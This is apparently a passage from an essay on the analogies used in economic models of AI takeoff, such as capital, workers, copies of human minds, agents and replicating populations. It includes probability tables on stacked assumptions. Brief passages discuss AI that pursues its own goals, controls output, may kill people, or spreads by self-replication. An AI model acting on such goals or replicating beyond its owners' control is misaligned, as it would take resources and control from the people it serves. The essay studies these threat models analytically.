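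One reply is that assumptions are easier to challenge in an open analogy than in a hidden one. A listener who hears that AI is like a chimpanzee can ask in what respect. Barnett offered his own picture of AIs as born into human society, shaped by people and integrated into everyday life. A critic pointed out that this description makes readers think of children without mentioning them. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as an evocative picture, not an argument. That is a fair defence, but the exchange shows how hard it is to describe future AI without borrowing from something familiar.

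Other critics argued that an analogy should be judged by the point it is meant to support. For example, physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to vibrating strings, and people accept the comparison even though a field can't be tied in a knot. The critics also questioned the golden retriever analogy, because people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species. Barnett replied that developers select AI for good behaviour, which is more like breeding dogs than catching wild animals.

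By that stage the two sides were discussing who selects AI systems and for what traits, a question that evidence can help to answer. Analogies with animals had led them to this question but couldn't settle it. Barnett is therefore right that analogies are weak evidence, though they can be a useful place to start, as his critics say.

### The machine as an analogy

Economists who avoid comparing AI with people usually compare it with machines. Calling AI "capital" likens it to looms and trucks, though the term may sound neutral. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against both comparisons.

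Its main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. He expected computers to play mechanically. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue stunned him with a pawn sacrifice that he thought only a person would make, and in 1997 it beat him in a match. Deep Blue found strong moves by searching through an enormous number of positions, without a human player's intuition or any passion for chess. Kasparov had assumed that a machine without human intuition couldn't make the moves that people find by intuition.

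Economists can make a similar mistake by assuming that AI will be as passive as older machines, such as trucks. In experiments, pricing algorithms have jointly kept prices high, and AI may one day have to enforce its owners' property rights. Economists who treat AI as capital therefore need evidence that it will do what its owners want, just as those who treat it as a person need evidence that it has human motives.

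*If Anyone Builds It* also says that advanced AI is more likely to be indifferent to people, and to kill them while pursuing its own goals. This doesn't follow from the failure of the comparisons with a person and a lawnmower. An AI unlike either could still be safe, so the prediction needs separate evidence about the goals that training produces.

### Common mistakes in takeoff models

Modellers and their readers can misuse a comparison with people in several ways:

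- They import a trait along with a label, for example by calling AI systems "workers" and then assuming that they spend wages in shops.
- They keep a human limit that copying removes, for example by assuming that an AI lawyer is too busy to prepare a tax return.
- They read a motive into a replication rule, for example by saying that Ely and Szentes' mutant machines want to take resources from people.
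- They present a narrow model as a forecast, for example by announcing that wages will peak when machines can do 80% of tasks, a figure from one example with a fixed stock of capital.

Inferring from a model's replication rule that AI systems want to replicate can lead to bad policy, because people can't bargain with a machine that simply copies its own software.

Kulveit is particularly critical of narrow models presented as forecasts. A narrow model is useful if its author states clearly where it applies, but it becomes a problem when summaries and social media posts repeat its conclusion without those conditions. If someone objects, defenders can point to the mathematics, which is usually correct.

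### Ten assumptions at 60% each

To illustrate the problem, Kulveit considers an analysis that depends on ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right and each able to reverse the result if wrong. Kulveit concludes that the analysis holds in only 0.6% of possible worlds.

The multiplication is correct, since 0.6 to the power of ten is about 0.006. But it applies only if the assumptions are independent and the conclusion needs all of them. Changing either condition has a large effect:

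| Situation | Chance that the argument works |
|---|---|
| Ten independent assumptions, all needed | 0.6% |
| Ten assumptions with a common cause, all needed | 17% |
| Ten independent assumptions, only three needed | 22% |
| Three independent arguments with three assumptions each, any one of which is enough | 52% |

The second row shows a case where AI has a 50% chance of developing slowly. Each assumption is 90% likely to hold if it does and 30% likely if it doesn't. Each is still 60% likely to hold overall, but the assumptions tend to hold or fail together.

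Assumptions can also conflict, which makes an analysis that relies on them less likely to hold. Kulveit gives the example of an economist who treats AI as capital that anyone can replicate while relying on comparative advantage to protect human jobs. If two assumptions are each 60% likely, the chance that both are true is 36% if they are independent, but can be as low as 20% if they conflict. Three such assumptions might never all be true at once.

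The fourth row reflects a point that Kuorikoski and colleagues take from the philosopher William Wimsatt. A long chain of reasoning is less secure than its weakest step, but several independent arguments for one conclusion can be more secure than the best of them. Takeoff models rarely provide arguments that are truly independent.

A conclusion can also be true even though the argument for it fails. Suppose each wrong assumption reverses a yes-or-no answer. Two wrong assumptions would then cancel out, so the answer would be right whenever an even number were wrong. With ten independent assumptions, each 60% likely to be true, this happens almost half the time. Such an analysis would be no better than tossing a coin, so Kulveit's warning about long lists of unstated assumptions is sound even where 0.6% is too low an estimate of the chance that the conclusion is true.

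Some conclusions about takeoff deserve more confidence than others partly because they depend on fewer assumptions. Fast growth may require only that AI can do nearly all work, that it is cheap and that its owners reinvest. For people to become rich as well, they must also own the machines and keep owning them. If the assumptions were independent and each 60% likely, there would be a 22% chance that all three assumptions for growth hold and an 8% chance that all five for wealth do.

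### One takeoff in five representations

Suppose AI becomes able to do nearly all work, including AI research and building computers, for less than people cost. Output rises from 100 to 1,000, and 700 of the 1,000 goes to running, repairing and building machines.

A count of human equivalents can help explain how output reached 1,000, but not who receives it. If AI is capital, the 700 is a cost and an investment that human owners have chosen and could cut to consume more. If AI systems are copies of people, part of the 700 is wages that the copies spend on hardware. If AI is an agent with its own goals, the 700 may belong to the AI, and people may be unable to reduce it. If AI is a population under selection, the 700 may keep rising because the machines that put most into copying themselves become more common.

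In the table, "no answer" marks a question that a representation leaves out. People can easily assume an answer without noticing. For example, someone who predicts explosive growth by counting AI researchers and concludes that everyone will be rich has also assumed that people will own what AI produces.

| Representation | Growth | Wages | Human consumption | Trait that drives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
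| Capital owned by people | Speeds up sharply if owners keep reinvesting | May rise at first; later results range from higher wages than before AI to a collapse | Can rise greatly in total; each person's share depends on what they own | Savings can buy AI labour, and AI owns nothing |
| Workforce counted in human equivalents | Explosive if research feedback is strong enough and many copies can work in parallel | No answer from the count alone | No answer | More computing power provides more workers |
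| Copies of human minds | Very fast; Hanson suggests that output doubles every month | Fall close to the cost of running an em | Depends on people's investments and on whether ems respect them | Copying, for growth and wages; human motives, for consumption |
| Agent with its own goals | Fast if the AI keeps investing | Fall towards zero in Korinek's model, with three exceptions; no answer in Growiec and Prettner's | Anything from great wealth to none | What the AI values and how much output it controls |
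| Population under selection | No answer | No answer | Falls to nothing if machines that favour replication spread unchecked; can last if people control or reward what gets copied | Who or what decides which systems multiply |
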